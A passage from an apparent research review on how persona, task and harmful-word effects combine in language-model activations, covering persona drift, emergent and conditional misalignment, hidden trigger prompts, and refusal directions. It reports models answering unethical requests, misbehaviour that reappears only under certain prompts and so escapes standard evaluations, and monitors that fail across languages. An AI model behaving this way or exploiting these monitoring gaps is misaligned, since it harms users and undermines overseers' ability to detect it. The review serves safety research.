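- The interaction is Q = h(X, Y) − h(X, B) − h(B, Y) + h(B, B).

The activation for the full role prompt is exactly h(B, B) + P + T + Q. The additive prediction leaves out Q.

The first grid crossed four famous figures (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks, for 12 pairs. The second crossed eight longer descriptions, such as a chef trained in classical French technique, with six tasks, for 48 pairs, and was run only on Gemma and the smaller Qwen model. Because pairs share baseline prompts, the second grid needed 63 different prompts rather than 192.

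### Replacing the activation with a sum

For the test, the researcher overwrote the model's activation on the full role prompt with h(B, B) + P + T and let the remaining layers run. The researcher also had the unmodified model write ten tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' probabilities at those ten positions. The divergence is zero if the substitution changes nothing.

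In Gemma, which has 26 layers, the median divergence at the last prompt token was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. A divergence of 1.371 nats per token means, roughly, that the modified model gives the original model's tokens a quarter of their original probability, on a geometric average. In all three models, addition worked best in an early-to-middle band of layers, at the last prompt token and the first two tokens of the answer. Some pairs in later layers did much worse than the median, and the researcher did not identify which combinations cause this.

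The tiny divergence at layer 6 may mean that the sum is very close to the true activation. But as in the calendar study, replacing the activation this early may have little effect, whatever the replacement, because later layers can still get information from the earlier tokens.

A second test of the role prompts controlled for this. Before running it, the researcher listed words typical of each long persona, such as "scalability" for a software engineer and "seasonal" for the chef. The researcher then checked how often those words appeared in the answers.

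| Condition | Answers with persona markers |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 66.7% |
| Additive prediction substituted | 58.3% |
| Persona shift removed from the activation | 62.5% |
| Persona text removed from the prompt | 4.2% |

An answer that stays in character after the substitution is poor evidence that the additive prediction got the persona right, even though 58.3% is close to 66.7%. The markers were just as common when the researcher removed the persona shift, and they nearly disappeared only without the persona text. All four percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the first three probably differ by just a few answers. An answer can therefore stay in character without the persona shift at this site.

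The later layers are more informative because the last token's activation there contains more of the information needed for the answer. An additive decomposition fails in these layers, similar to how interactions grew in the later layers in the calendar and Markov-chain experiments.

### Why a stored vector could not replace the persona text

The researcher tested whether a nearly additive activation makes it possible to store the sum and leave out the persona description, which can be long. Inserting the stored additive prediction into a baseline prompt without the persona text, whether at one site or across many layers, did not bring the model's output close to its output for the full role prompt.

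The missing interaction can't explain this failure, because the researcher also inserted the true activation h(X, Y), recorded from the full role prompt, and that failed too. This activation contains P, T and Q exactly, so a better decomposition would not have helped.

The problem is that the measurement covers only the last prompt token. As the model generates an answer, its attention blocks use the keys and values stored for every earlier token, including those in the persona description. Overwriting the activation at the last prompt token leaves the baseline persona's keys and values in place, and the model still uses them to generate every new token.

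The answer to the calendar problem was a single token, so a late activation at the last position could determine it, but a persona has to influence a whole response. Variance shares at one position, even with every interaction included, describe only what the model represents at that position. Other work, such as *The Assistant Axis* (2026), measures personas on the responses themselves. In that paper, persona components explained 19% to 34% of the activation variance across ordinary chat responses.

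### Effects from a baseline and effects from an average

The persona shift P is a simple effect, measured on the baseline task, rather than a main effect. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, call the whole scheme an anchored decomposition, which goes back at least to Sobol' in 1969. It sets the other factors to fixed reference values, whereas functional ANOVA averages over them. It doesn't require independent factors or any assumption about how often each level occurs. But its terms need not be orthogonal, so their squared lengths don't add up to the variance, and all of them depend on the chosen baseline. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), which deals with simulated people, uses the averaged version of the interaction.

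The two versions are easy to convert for a two-by-two grid. Measured from h(B, B), the four activations are 0, P, T and P + T + Q. Averaging them gives

- mean = P/2 + T/2 + Q/4
- main effect of persona X = P/2 + Q/4
- main effect of task Y = T/2 + Q/4
- interaction in the cell (X, Y) = Q/4

The main effects of the baseline levels have the opposite sign. Each main effect contains a quarter of Q, and the interaction in every cell is only plus or minus Q/4.

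Suppose that P, T and Q are perpendicular and all have length L. The joint shift P + T + Q then has squared length 3L², so the interaction is 1/√3, or 58%, of its length. The variances are

V(persona) = L²/4 + L²/16 = 5L²/16

V(task) = 5L²/16

V(interaction) = L²/16

They sum to 11L²/16, so the interaction holds 1/11, or 9%, of the variance.

Both percentages describe the same four activations. Part of the gap arises because one compares lengths and the other compares squared lengths, and 58% squared is 33%. The rest arises because Q occurs in only one of the four cells, and averaging attributes much of it to the persona and the task. The first percentage is the right one for predicting an activation from the baseline, and the second for judging how well main effects summarize the grid.

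In the substitution test, the additive prediction from the baseline misses h(X, Y) by all of Q, while the mean plus the main effects would miss it by only Q/4. The role-prompt experiment was therefore a harder test of additivity than substituting main effects would have been. However, this comparison unfairly favors the main effects, because they are computed from averages that already include h(X, Y).

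The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a variable is 1 only when both factors are present, and the baseline has neither. Then P and T are both zero and the whole joint shift is interaction, but the main effects still account for two thirds of the variance. If the variable is instead the exclusive-or of the two factors, each single shift is 1 and the interaction is −2, so the baseline method finds two clear single effects even though both main effects are zero.

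In a larger grid, the choice of baseline affects many results at once. Writing γ for the averaged interaction in each cell,

Q = γ(X, Y) − γ(X, B) − γ(B, Y) + γ(B, B)

If the four terms are equally long and orthogonal, Q is twice as long as each of them. The last term also enters the interactions of all 48 pairs, so an unusual baseline prompt would distort every one. For example, giving advice may suit a thoughtful person better than an investigative journalist. The 63 prompts form a complete grid of nine personas and seven tasks, so the same recordings would also yield true main effects and variance shares, which would be comparable with the interaction shares of up to 24% found for words and their grammatical classes.

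### Cues about the user

A persona can also belong to the user. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studies conversations that hint at a user's race, gender or age through details such as food, hobbies or slang, and end with a request for five films. Its experiment on pairs of cues has the same four-prompt structure, with a neutral conversation as the baseline. Conversations with only one kind of cue used neutral filler in place of the other, to keep the amount of each cue constant. Yan, Wu and Le tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50 scenarios for each combination.

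They fitted the joint shift in each conversation as a weighted sum of the two single-cue shifts. On average, the fit left a remainder 35% as long as the joint shift, compared with 56% when they used only one of the two shifts. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, so each cue contributed somewhat less than it did alone. Plain addition fixes both weights at 1 and so can't fit better, which means the interaction Q is at least 35% as long as the joint shift on average. If the single shifts are perpendicular and equally long, 35% corresponds to only about 3% to 4% of the variance in a balanced two-by-two grid, by the conversion above.

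This near-additivity holds within a conversation. When Yan, Wu and Le used the single-cue shifts from another conversation about a different scenario, the fit explained less than 10% of the joint shift's length. Each conversation had its own random selection of cues, so the level "race cue" covers many different texts. An average over conversations keeps only what their shifts have in common, so it loses most of the additive structure, which is specific to each conversation.

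The shared part can still influence the output. Researchers averaged the single-cue shifts and removed the resulting direction, at up to five times the strength of an exact projection. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction reduced the share of films with gender-stereotyped content by 17 percentage points and hardly changed the share with race-stereotyped content. In Qwen3-8B, an attempt to remove just one of the race and age directions reduced both race- and age-stereotyped content by more than 10 points. Of 18 such attempts across three models, seven significantly reduced the targeted content, and only three of those seven left the other kind unchanged.

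With two cues, the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes each cue caused alone. This figure isn't comparable with the measurement of the activations, so it doesn't show that the output is less additive. The researchers measured the change in output as a distance between descriptions of the recommended films, and a distance can't be negative. Incidental changes to the list count twice in the sum of the two single-cue distances but only once in the two-cue distance, so some shortfall would appear even if the underlying effects added up perfectly.

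In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same design to a user's history and a list of 13 preference factors they inferred from many users' interactions. One factor is whether an explanation fits what the user already knows. The four prompts contain only the history, only the factors, both, or neither. They define the interaction by the same formula as Q but divide its length by the sum of the lengths of the two single shifts. In the example with three perpendicular shifts of equal length, this ratio is 50%, while the other measures gave 58% and 9% for the same activations.

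Their results give only indirect evidence on additivity. They measured the overlap between the three main directions of the history shifts and those of the factor shifts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.236 in Qwen3-8B and 0.370 in Gemma-3-4B, compared with 0.023 for random directions. The joint shift was also longer on average than either single shift. Neither finding determines the size of the interaction, because two shifts can overlap whether or not they combine additively, and exact addition would also produce a longer joint shift unless the two pointed in sufficiently opposite directions.

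### Persona effects on new questions

A persona direction is most useful if it works on questions the researcher did not test. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using models' answers rather than their activations. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured the change in the log odds of answering A over B. The study covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a further-trained version.

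They tested two rules for predicting how training changes persona effects. The simpler rule multiplies every effect by the same number, and the richer one uses a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and task type. They fitted both on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. The richer rule was reliably better in two of the seven pairs, where it removed 8% of the remaining squared error in OLMo-3 and 6% in Qwen2.5. In the five pairs with some evidence of a benefit, one term per attribute plus one term per task type achieved 71% to 93% of the improvement, so the multipliers were close to additive.

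Each prediction starts from the base model's measured effect on the same question, so it already includes any interaction between persona and question in the base model. The rule only has to predict how training changes that effect. These results therefore don't show that an average persona effect predicts the effect on a new question.

The learned multipliers often failed to transfer to other model pairs or reworded prompts. When Zhou and colleagues borrowed multipliers from another model pair and adjusted only their overall strength, the predictions were worse than with a single common multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. After they reworded the prompts, fitting new multipliers worked better than reusing the old ones in all six pairs tested. The old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but a large shared component hid the differences that mattered for prediction. When the researchers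 subtracted the common average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

The rest of the persona matters even more. Inside a full profile of a fictional person, an attribute's effect was only 2% to 10% as large as in a short prompt containing only that attribute. Suppose the attribute and the presence of a profile are the two factors in a decomposition. If the attribute's effect keeps its direction but shrinks to a fraction s when the profile is present, its main effect is proportional to (1 + s)/2 and the interaction to (1 − s)/2. The interaction then accounts for 40% to 48% of the variance due to the attribute. This interaction may reflect the length of the profile or the position of the added line more than the profile's meaning, and the small effects measured inside the profile are sensitive to numerical rounding.

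Persona effects can reverse between tasks. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted neurons associated with five personality traits to produce a high and a low version of each. Averaged over four models, all ten versions raised scores on an instruction-following test by 11 to 15 percentage points and lowered scores on a reasoning test, one by 39.5 points.

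Here too, the interpretation depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues measured each effect relative to the unmodified model, and opposite settings of the same trait changed the score in the same direction. Much of the "persona effect" may therefore come from altering the neurons at all. Comparing the high and low settings with each other cancels any effect they share. The average absolute difference between them was 12 points for openness and 4 for neuroticism.

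Most designs can't separate an interaction between persona and question from noise. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), persona accounted for 3.75% of the variance in responses to workplace-style judgment scenarios, and the scenario for about 39%. The remaining 57% combined their interaction with everything else. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) separated the interaction from noise better by having two language models independently rewrite 1,000 consumer complaints in 36 styles, which varied the writer's apparent age, location, education and social status. A third model then gave probabilities for three possible remedies.

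The main effect of the writer's persona accounted for 0.04% of the variance between versions of the same complaint. Persona effects that were specific to a complaint and recurred in both sets of rewrites accounted for 1.5%. Persona thus had little influence overall, but about 97% of its replicated effect was interaction, because a style that helped one complaint could hurt another, and these effects canceled in the average. Another 39% of the variance was specific to one combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model. Priest attributes most of this to paraphrasing but can't rule out further persona effects, so the interaction could be larger than 1.5%.

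## Persona shifts that the prompt labels do not record

A model's persona can change while the labeled prompt factors stay the same. A model may start a conversation as a helpful assistant and, without any new instruction, end it by promising to be the user's sole companion. Further training may also change the persona a model adopts in response to the same prompt. If the system prompt is the only factor in a decomposition, drift during a conversation goes into the within-cell remainder. The effects of training also go there if the data pool activations from before and after it. They appear as a main effect or an interaction only if the model version is a factor.

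### Averaging over questions and roles

Researchers track personas using directions computed from averages. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method for finding these directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information). The method generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviors and takes the difference in average activations between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. Anthropic tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and the vector was already active before the model began an evil response. The test of this early activation used system prompts written to encourage or discourage the trait, so it largely checked whether the vector follows a labeled factor.

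*The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, uses a much larger set of personas, with 275 roles ranging from editor to ghost. It combines five system prompts for each role with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 responses per role in each of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It also collects 1,200 responses from each model's default persona. A language model then judges how fully each response adopts its role. The axis is the average activation for the default persona minus the average over the fully adopted roles.

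On a balanced grid, this difference in means is the main effect of the default persona multiplied by a constant. But filtering the responses makes the grid somewhat unbalanced. If the same questions discourage role-playing for every role, part of their effect can leak into the axis, as the effect of harm leaked into the villain direction.

### Drift during a conversation

To study drift, the researchers had another language model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The tested model had no system prompt. Its activations drifted only slightly in conversations about coding or writing and stayed in the Assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved towards the role-playing end of the axis and finished at much lower values. The pattern was the same in all three tested models, whichever of three other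 models played the user.

The model's position on the axis depends most on the latest user message. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. An embedding of the message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. Some of the explained variance in position may reflect differences between the four topics, but it is clearly not noise. A decomposition by system prompt would still leave all of it in the residual. If the researcher adds topic and turn as factors, the average difference between topics becomes a main effect, and any widening of that difference over the conversation becomes an interaction.

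A direction found from main effects can thus read variation that the main-effect term does not contain. Let v be the unit vector along the axis, and let the persona instruction be the only factor. Then

⟨h − μ, v⟩ = ⟨α, v⟩ + ⟨ε, v⟩

The instruction stays the same as a conversation drifts, so the main effect α is constant and all the movement is in the residual ε. A monitor that projects the whole activation onto v detects the drift, but replacing the activation with the mean plus the main effect would erase the drift.

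Position on the axis also predicts behavior, though only moderately. The researchers began 2,750 conversations with different combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The position of the first response correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15% to 27% of the variance. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Because the experiment assigned roles explicitly, it doesn't measure how well spontaneous drift predicts harm.

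One conversation with Qwen 3 32B shows more clearly that a model's activations can shift while its persona instruction stays in place. The first message told the model to play a broker of insider information, and the model answered several unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought its activations back to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, although the original instruction was still in the conversation.

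Interventions provide better evidence that the models use the information along the axis. Activation capping raises the projection onto v to a fixed minimum whenever it falls lower. With the best settings, this reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that assign a persona willing to break the rules) by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests. It also prevented harmful replies in simulated conversations where drift had led a model to encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts.

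Coding may be less protective in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured the behavior of 23 models at 12 points in a coding session of 1,242 turns and found that drift was common but varied widely across models. The average gaps ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points on a judge's scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully the Assistant). These scores measure style and behavior, so they don't directly contradict the activation results, but the activation results came from conversations of at most 15 turns.

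### Training on narrow harmful data

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can change a persona more permanently. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training strengthens a malicious persona the model already represents.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a persona in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a few of many learned directions, called features. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activity rose. Because they averaged over the same prompts in both versions, this ranking uses only the main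 effect of training.

The main effect was enough to find a feature that affects the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues steered with the top 1,000 features and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

However, the size of a feature's average shift poorly predicts its influence. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis in four open-weight models, comparing training on harmful advice with training on good advice in the same fields. Steering with a single feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, while training on harmful advice produced at most 35%. But the ranking by average shift did not correlate with the effect of steering. The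 paper tested only about 30 features per model, chosen from those that had shifted most, so the ranking might still help to separate these from the rest.

Nadaf (2026) tested whether the persona structure exists before the harmful training in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. He then stacked the resulting differences and extracted their main directions, which retains some of the interaction between persona and prompt that averaging over prompts would remove. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the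 narrow behavior in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked the harmful training as a whole. All the results come from one model.

Training can also change how personas differ from each other. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave 1,000 persona prompts to the original Qwen3-235B, a version trained on insecure code and a version trained on secure code. They calculated the effective number of directions along which the personas varied. In the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. The drop was about seven percentage points smaller after training on secure code.

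Their calculation subtracts the average persona first, so its result would not change if training moved every persona by the same vector. The drop therefore requires an interaction between persona and training. The drop was small and uneven in most layers, and there was only one training run for each kind of code.

The effect of training also depends on the prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before training, it was −0.07. The −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to any single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged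 the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer.

They argue that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil, harmfulness was not consistently related to distance, with a correlation of −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. The directions that training produced also varied with the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. Removing an average direction derived from one training set can therefore worsen the misalignment caused by another, even in the same base model.

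### Behavior that returns under particular prompts

The interaction between training and prompt is most obvious after attempts to prevent emergent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the harmful training examples and leave it out after training. They hope the model will link the harmful behavior to the instruction instead of behaving that way in general.

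In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this and other remedies can hide the behavior without removing it. They also trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked ordinary questions with or without a system prompt that requested the answer in a coding template. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied inoculated models under a wider range of system prompts. The percentages below are rates of misaligned answers.

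| Model and training | No system prompt | Prompt from or resembling training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful advice with inoculation | 1.2% | 48.1% |

The last row alone doesn't establish an interaction, because the inoculation prompt asks for malice and could affect the original model too. Dubiński and colleagues address this by comparing models on harmless prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" elicited substantial misalignment from inoculated GPT-4.1 models, but not from the original model or one trained on secure code. In another experiment, a model inoculated with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character sometimes claimed to be Hitler when told never to do so.

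Kwon and colleagues asked why some prompts bring the behavior back. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and 14B separately on five sets of harmful advice, always with the "malicious, evil" instruction. They then tested each model under 18 system prompts, sampling 50 responses to each of eight questions under each prompt. On other questions, they recorded the activation at the last prompt token and compared it with the average activation for the training examples.

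| Rank correlation with the returning behavior | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: similarity of activations | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Misalignment: similarity of prompt text | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters: similarity of activations | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Capital letters: similarity of prompt text | −0.24 | −0.19 |

The capital-letter rows come from models trained to answer in another language and in capitals, with an inoculation prompt asking for the capitals. In both experiments, the model's representation of a prompt predicted the prompt's effect better than the wording did. But Kwon and colleagues correlated similarity with the trained model's behavior, not with how much that behavior increased from the original model. The correlations therefore combine the prompt's own effect with its interaction with training. They are also not evidence that the similarity causes the behavior,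 since no experiment changed the activations.

Whether averaging over prompts would have hidden the behavior depends on what fraction of the prompts in the grid trigger it. Suppose training shifts the activation by d under a fraction p of the prompts and has no effect under the others. The main-effect difference between the trained and original models is then p·d. In a balanced grid of model versions and prompts, the main effect of training has variance p²‖d‖²/4, and its interaction with the prompt has variance p(1 − p)‖d‖²/4. The main effect therefore accounts for a fraction p of the variance due to training. If one prompt in 18 is a trigger, this is about 6%, and nearly all the variance is in the interaction, as with other rare conjunctions.

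The average difference would still point along d, but an average misalignment rate is less informative. If a model misbehaved 48.1% of the time under one of 18 prompts and 1.2% under the others, the average would be 3.8%. If the trigger were one prompt in a thousand, the average would be 1.25%, close to the 1.2% rate without the trigger. A standard evaluation with no system prompt measures only the simple effect of training in that one condition, so it can miss the behavior however many questions it includes.

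Varying the prompts during training helps, much as it did for truth probes. Standard inoculation puts the same instruction on every example, so the training data contain no demonstrations of good behavior under other prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside clean examples amounting to 5% of the data, paired them with varied prompts that did not request the bad behavior, and repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. In all six experiments, the bad behavior appeared less often under unrelated prompts than after standard inoculation. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt worked less well on average, so the varied prompts contributed to the improvement. The behavior still appeared when a prompt explicitly asked for it.

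### What a single persona axis misses

Researchers choose the roles and the contrast that define a persona axis. In *The Assistant Axis*, the main component of variation between the 275 roles was very similar in all three models, but Gemma's third component was nearly orthogonal to those of Qwen and Llama. Depending on the model, it took between 4 and 19 components to explain 70% of the variance between roles. Even a large shift along one of the other components may barely change a model's position on the Assistant Axis. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, and explicitly not as a unique direction for the Assistant persona.

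A model that behaves harmfully may not describe itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned. A direction based on how a model describes itself could therefore miss harmful models that identify as aligned.

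The original axis also leaves out the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted an axis in each of 31 languages from Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886, so noise explains little of the difference.

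The English axis is thus a simple effect of persona, measured in one language. The English and Swahili simple effects have a cosine of 0.378, so in a balanced grid of the two languages, the interaction with language accounts for at least 31% of the variance due to the contrast between the Assistant and the roles. Correcting for noise lowers this minimum only to about 30%. For English and Spanish, the minimum is 4%.

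A monitor calibrated in English could therefore be inaccurate in other languages. Yoo and colleagues found that the default persona in all 30 other languages fell below the minimum for activation capping set in English, so the cap would alter even ordinary responses. The choice of axis had a smaller effect on steering. In nine languages, steering the model away from the Assistant along the language's own axis produced harmful answers only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering it along the English axis.

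## Refusal: a shift shared across prompts and words

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction per model controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found each direction by subtracting the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse even harmless requests, and after it was removed they rarely refused harmful ones. This is probably the strongest case for main effects in safety research.

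However, the design had a single factor with two levels: harmful instructions from safety test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The direction therefore also includes any other difference between the two sources, such as topic or phrasing, much as the villain direction included harm. A single factor also can't show whether harm shifts the activation in the same way in every prompt.

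Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of source prompts matters. They wrote pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in a phrase that should make the model decline, by making the request ambiguous, harmful or about something invented. In Qwen3-4B, directions computed from 64 such pairs changed the refusal rate more than directions from separately collected prompts. All the directions had the same length, so a direction that also captured unrelated differences between prompts had a smaller refusal component. The test prompts used the same templates as the pairs, which may have favored the directions computed from those pairs.

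### Crossing prompts with words

*Which Words a Model Fears* goes further and varies the prompt and the harmful word independently. The grid has 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each made up of a word associated with harm and a neutral word of matching length, such as "illegal" and "compass". The researchers appended each word to each prompt and recorded the activation in a late layer, just before the answer. They then subtracted the neutral version from the harmful one:

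D(p, w) = h(prompt p, harm word of pair w) − h(prompt p, neutral word of pair w)

The subtraction removes everything the two versions have in common, including the effect of appending a word at all. The researchers split the 2,304 differences into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average difference over the whole grid. A is the main effect of prompt, B is the main effect of word pair, and I is their interaction, defined as for any two-factor grid.

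The table gives each part's share of the average squared length of D in Qwen3.5-4B, at the last two tokens of the prompt.

| Part | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, μ | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Prompt, A | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Word pair, B | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Prompt and word pair, I | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Interactions account for about 70% of the variance due to harmful wording. Each D is already a difference between two levels of a factor, harmful wording, so μ is the main-effect difference for that factor in the full grid of wording, prompt and word pair. A is the interaction of wording with the prompt, B is its interaction with the word pair, and I is the three-way interaction, which alone accounts for the 23% in the first column. The main effect accounts for the remaining 30% of the variance, so the first-order index of harmful wording is 30% of its total index. At the last token,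 it is 21%.

Some of the 70% is unrelated to harm. Two different words would produce different activations even if neither related to harm, and this contributes to B. The pairing is also partly arbitrary, since exchanging neutral words between pairs would change B and I but not μ or A. Each cell has no replicates, so the I term combines repeatable interactions with effects of the exact wording. The prompt part, A, is harder to dismiss because it means the same 24 word swaps shift the activation differently in different prompts. The shift may simply be larger along μ in some prompts, but the shares alone aren't enough to determine this.

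If we treat the prompts and word pairs as random samples, chance adds only about 0.01 (0.32/96 + 0.15/24) to the shared part's share, so the shared part is not a sampling accident. For 21 of the 24 word pairs, the average difference over all prompts had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.96 with μ. Individual differences are less alike than these averages. A typical single difference D would have a cosine of about 0.55 (√0.30) with μ if the interactions were perpendicular to μ.

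The shares depend heavily on where they are measured. At the appended word, 70% to 88% of the squared length was specific to the word, and the difference barely predicted refusal. Measuring only there would have suggested that main effects are almost irrelevant to refusal. At the end of the prompt, the shared part exceeded the word part from layer 12 onwards. The model's feed-forward blocks contributed 73% of the shift along μ, nearly all of it from layer 18 on.

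### How the main-effect direction reads an interaction

Testing a direction on the same 2,304 differences used to compute it would inflate the result, because each difference contributes to the average. The researchers avoided this by cross-fitting. They independently divided the prompts and the word pairs into four groups each. To test one group of prompts with one group of word pairs, they computed μ only from cells whose prompt and word pair both belonged to other groups. With groups of equal size, each direction came from 72 prompts and 18 word pairs and was tested on 24 new prompts and 6 new word pairs.

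Let u be the unit vector along μ. The projection of one difference is then

⟨D(p, w), u⟩ = ⟨μ, u⟩ + ⟨A(p), u⟩ + ⟨B(w), u⟩ + ⟨I(p, w), u⟩

This projection was positive in 95% of the test cells, so harm words nearly always shifted the activation in the same direction, even with new prompts and new words.

The researchers also measured how much the harm word changed the refusal rate in each cell. They then used regression to remove the average effect of each prompt and each word pair from both the projection and the refusal change. In the formula, this removes the first three terms on the right and leaves only the interaction I. After this removal, the rank correlation between the projection and the refusal change was 0.65.

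So a direction found by averaging out the interactions still picks up one of them, as in the earlier conjunction example. The main-effect term alone would not have been enough for this prediction. If we replaced every D with μ, or even with μ + A + B, the projection would have no residual after the regression. A monitor for refusal, like one for persona drift, therefore has to project the whole activation.

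The correlation doesn't measure how much of I lies along u. That part could be small, and the model may make little use of the rest, as with some of the orderly interactions in calendar arithmetic. The result also comes from only one model. The researchers ran a less strict test on all eight models in the paper, in which they inserted harm words into 136 other prompts and did not remove the prompt and word effects. The shift along each model's own direction had a rank correlation of 0.32 to 0.77 with the increase in refusal.

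### Changing refusal with the shared direction

Interventions on eight models from four families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, show that the models use the shared direction. Adding 1.5 times μ to the activations for unmodified prompts raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points. Subtracting the same amount after inserting a harm word reversed 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Halving the amount produced a smaller effect of the same sign in every model, while random vectors of equal length changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

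In Llama-3.2-3B, more than half of the increase remained even though the dose exceeded the average shift. The interactions may be responsible, but the intervention also left earlier tokens unchanged, and the model can still get information from them, as happened when researchers tried to replace persona text with a stored vector.

A finer test on Qwen3.5-4B isolated the main effect. The researchers subtracted μ/2 from the harmful version and added μ/2 to the neutral one, which removed the shared part from the difference between them and left A + B + I. In 288 test cells, refusal fell by 8.0 points in the harmful version and rose by 8.6 in the neutral one. A second measure, whether the response provided what the user asked for, changed by similar amounts in the opposite direction. The main effect thus influences refusal on its own. Measuring how much refusal depends on the other 70% would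 require removing the interactions and keeping μ.

### One direction or several

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of request mostly had cosines above 0.95.

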